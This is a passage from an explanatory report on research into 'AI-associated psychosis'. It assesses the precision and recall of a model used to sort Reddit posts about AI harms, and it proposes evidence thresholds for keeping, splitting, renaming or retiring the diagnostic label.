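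The size of the collection is a poor measure of how much harm there is. When the researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had selected, only 35 were about harm from AI. At that rate, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts are about something else. Almost half of the posts also received a label for user frustration, which includes minor annoyances.

The model also missed some relevant posts, and its reported recall (the share of relevant posts it found) of 97% is probably too high. That figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of selected and rejected posts, but the model rejected about nine posts for every one it selected. The figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts in the sample was relevant. If 2% of all rejected posts were relevant, the model missed about 100,000 and its recall was nearer 80%, though one post is too little evidence for a firm estimate.

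Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the general population. The posts are most useful for deciding what to ask in a survey or a clinic, and for dating sudden changes so that researchers can compare them with model releases. They might also help keep "AI psychosis" from getting all the attention, since people can describe a harm on Reddit before it has a name.

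### When to keep, split, rename or retire a label

Researchers should decide how they will judge a label before they have the results. Otherwise, its supporters can interpret almost any result as support for it. For example, they could take a rise in cases as proof that the harm is real and a fall as proof that the safeguards worked.

The tests below are suggestions for AI-associated psychosis, and a panel of experts and patients might choose different thresholds.

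| Decision | Test |
|---|---|
| Keep | Raters agree well on new records (kappa of at least 0.6), and chatbot use raises the risk of psychosis or changes its course or treatment |
| Split | Raters can reliably separate two groups of cases, and the groups have different causes, courses or treatments |
| Rename | The cases belong together but the name describes them badly, for example because at least 80% have delusions and no other psychotic symptom |
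| Retire | Large studies rule out a rise of more than 20% in new episodes or relapses among heavy users, and chatbot use makes no difference to course or treatment |

A registry could provide evidence for splitting the label. If most patients with no earlier symptoms recovered within weeks and stayed well, while most of those with earlier symptoms later developed schizophrenia, a single name would hide a difference that matters to patients. The move from "internet addiction" to gaming disorder was a similar split, although researchers made it before they had good data.

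A new name would help if the old one misleads people about the cause or the symptoms. For example, "EVALI" still suggests that ordinary e-cigarettes are to blame. But people searching for the old name may miss newer research, so changing it for a slightly better one is probably not worthwhile.

Retiring a label should require strong evidence, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose researchers follow 100,000 heavy users for a year and find 27 first episodes of psychosis, exactly the number they expected. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to expected cases would be about 0.7 to 1.5, so heavy use could still raise the risk by almost half. With a million heavy users and 266 cases, again as expected, the interval would be about 0.9 to 1.13. That would rule out a 20% increase, provided the expected number was right for heavy users.

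The evidence may still be too weak to pass any of these tests after several years, so the panel should set a review date, perhaps three years after it agrees on a working definition, and decide what happens if the result is inconclusive. In that case, hospitals and regulators should probably stop using the label in official statistics but keep recording patients' symptoms and chatbot use, so that researchers can regroup the old cases if they later find a better way to classify them.
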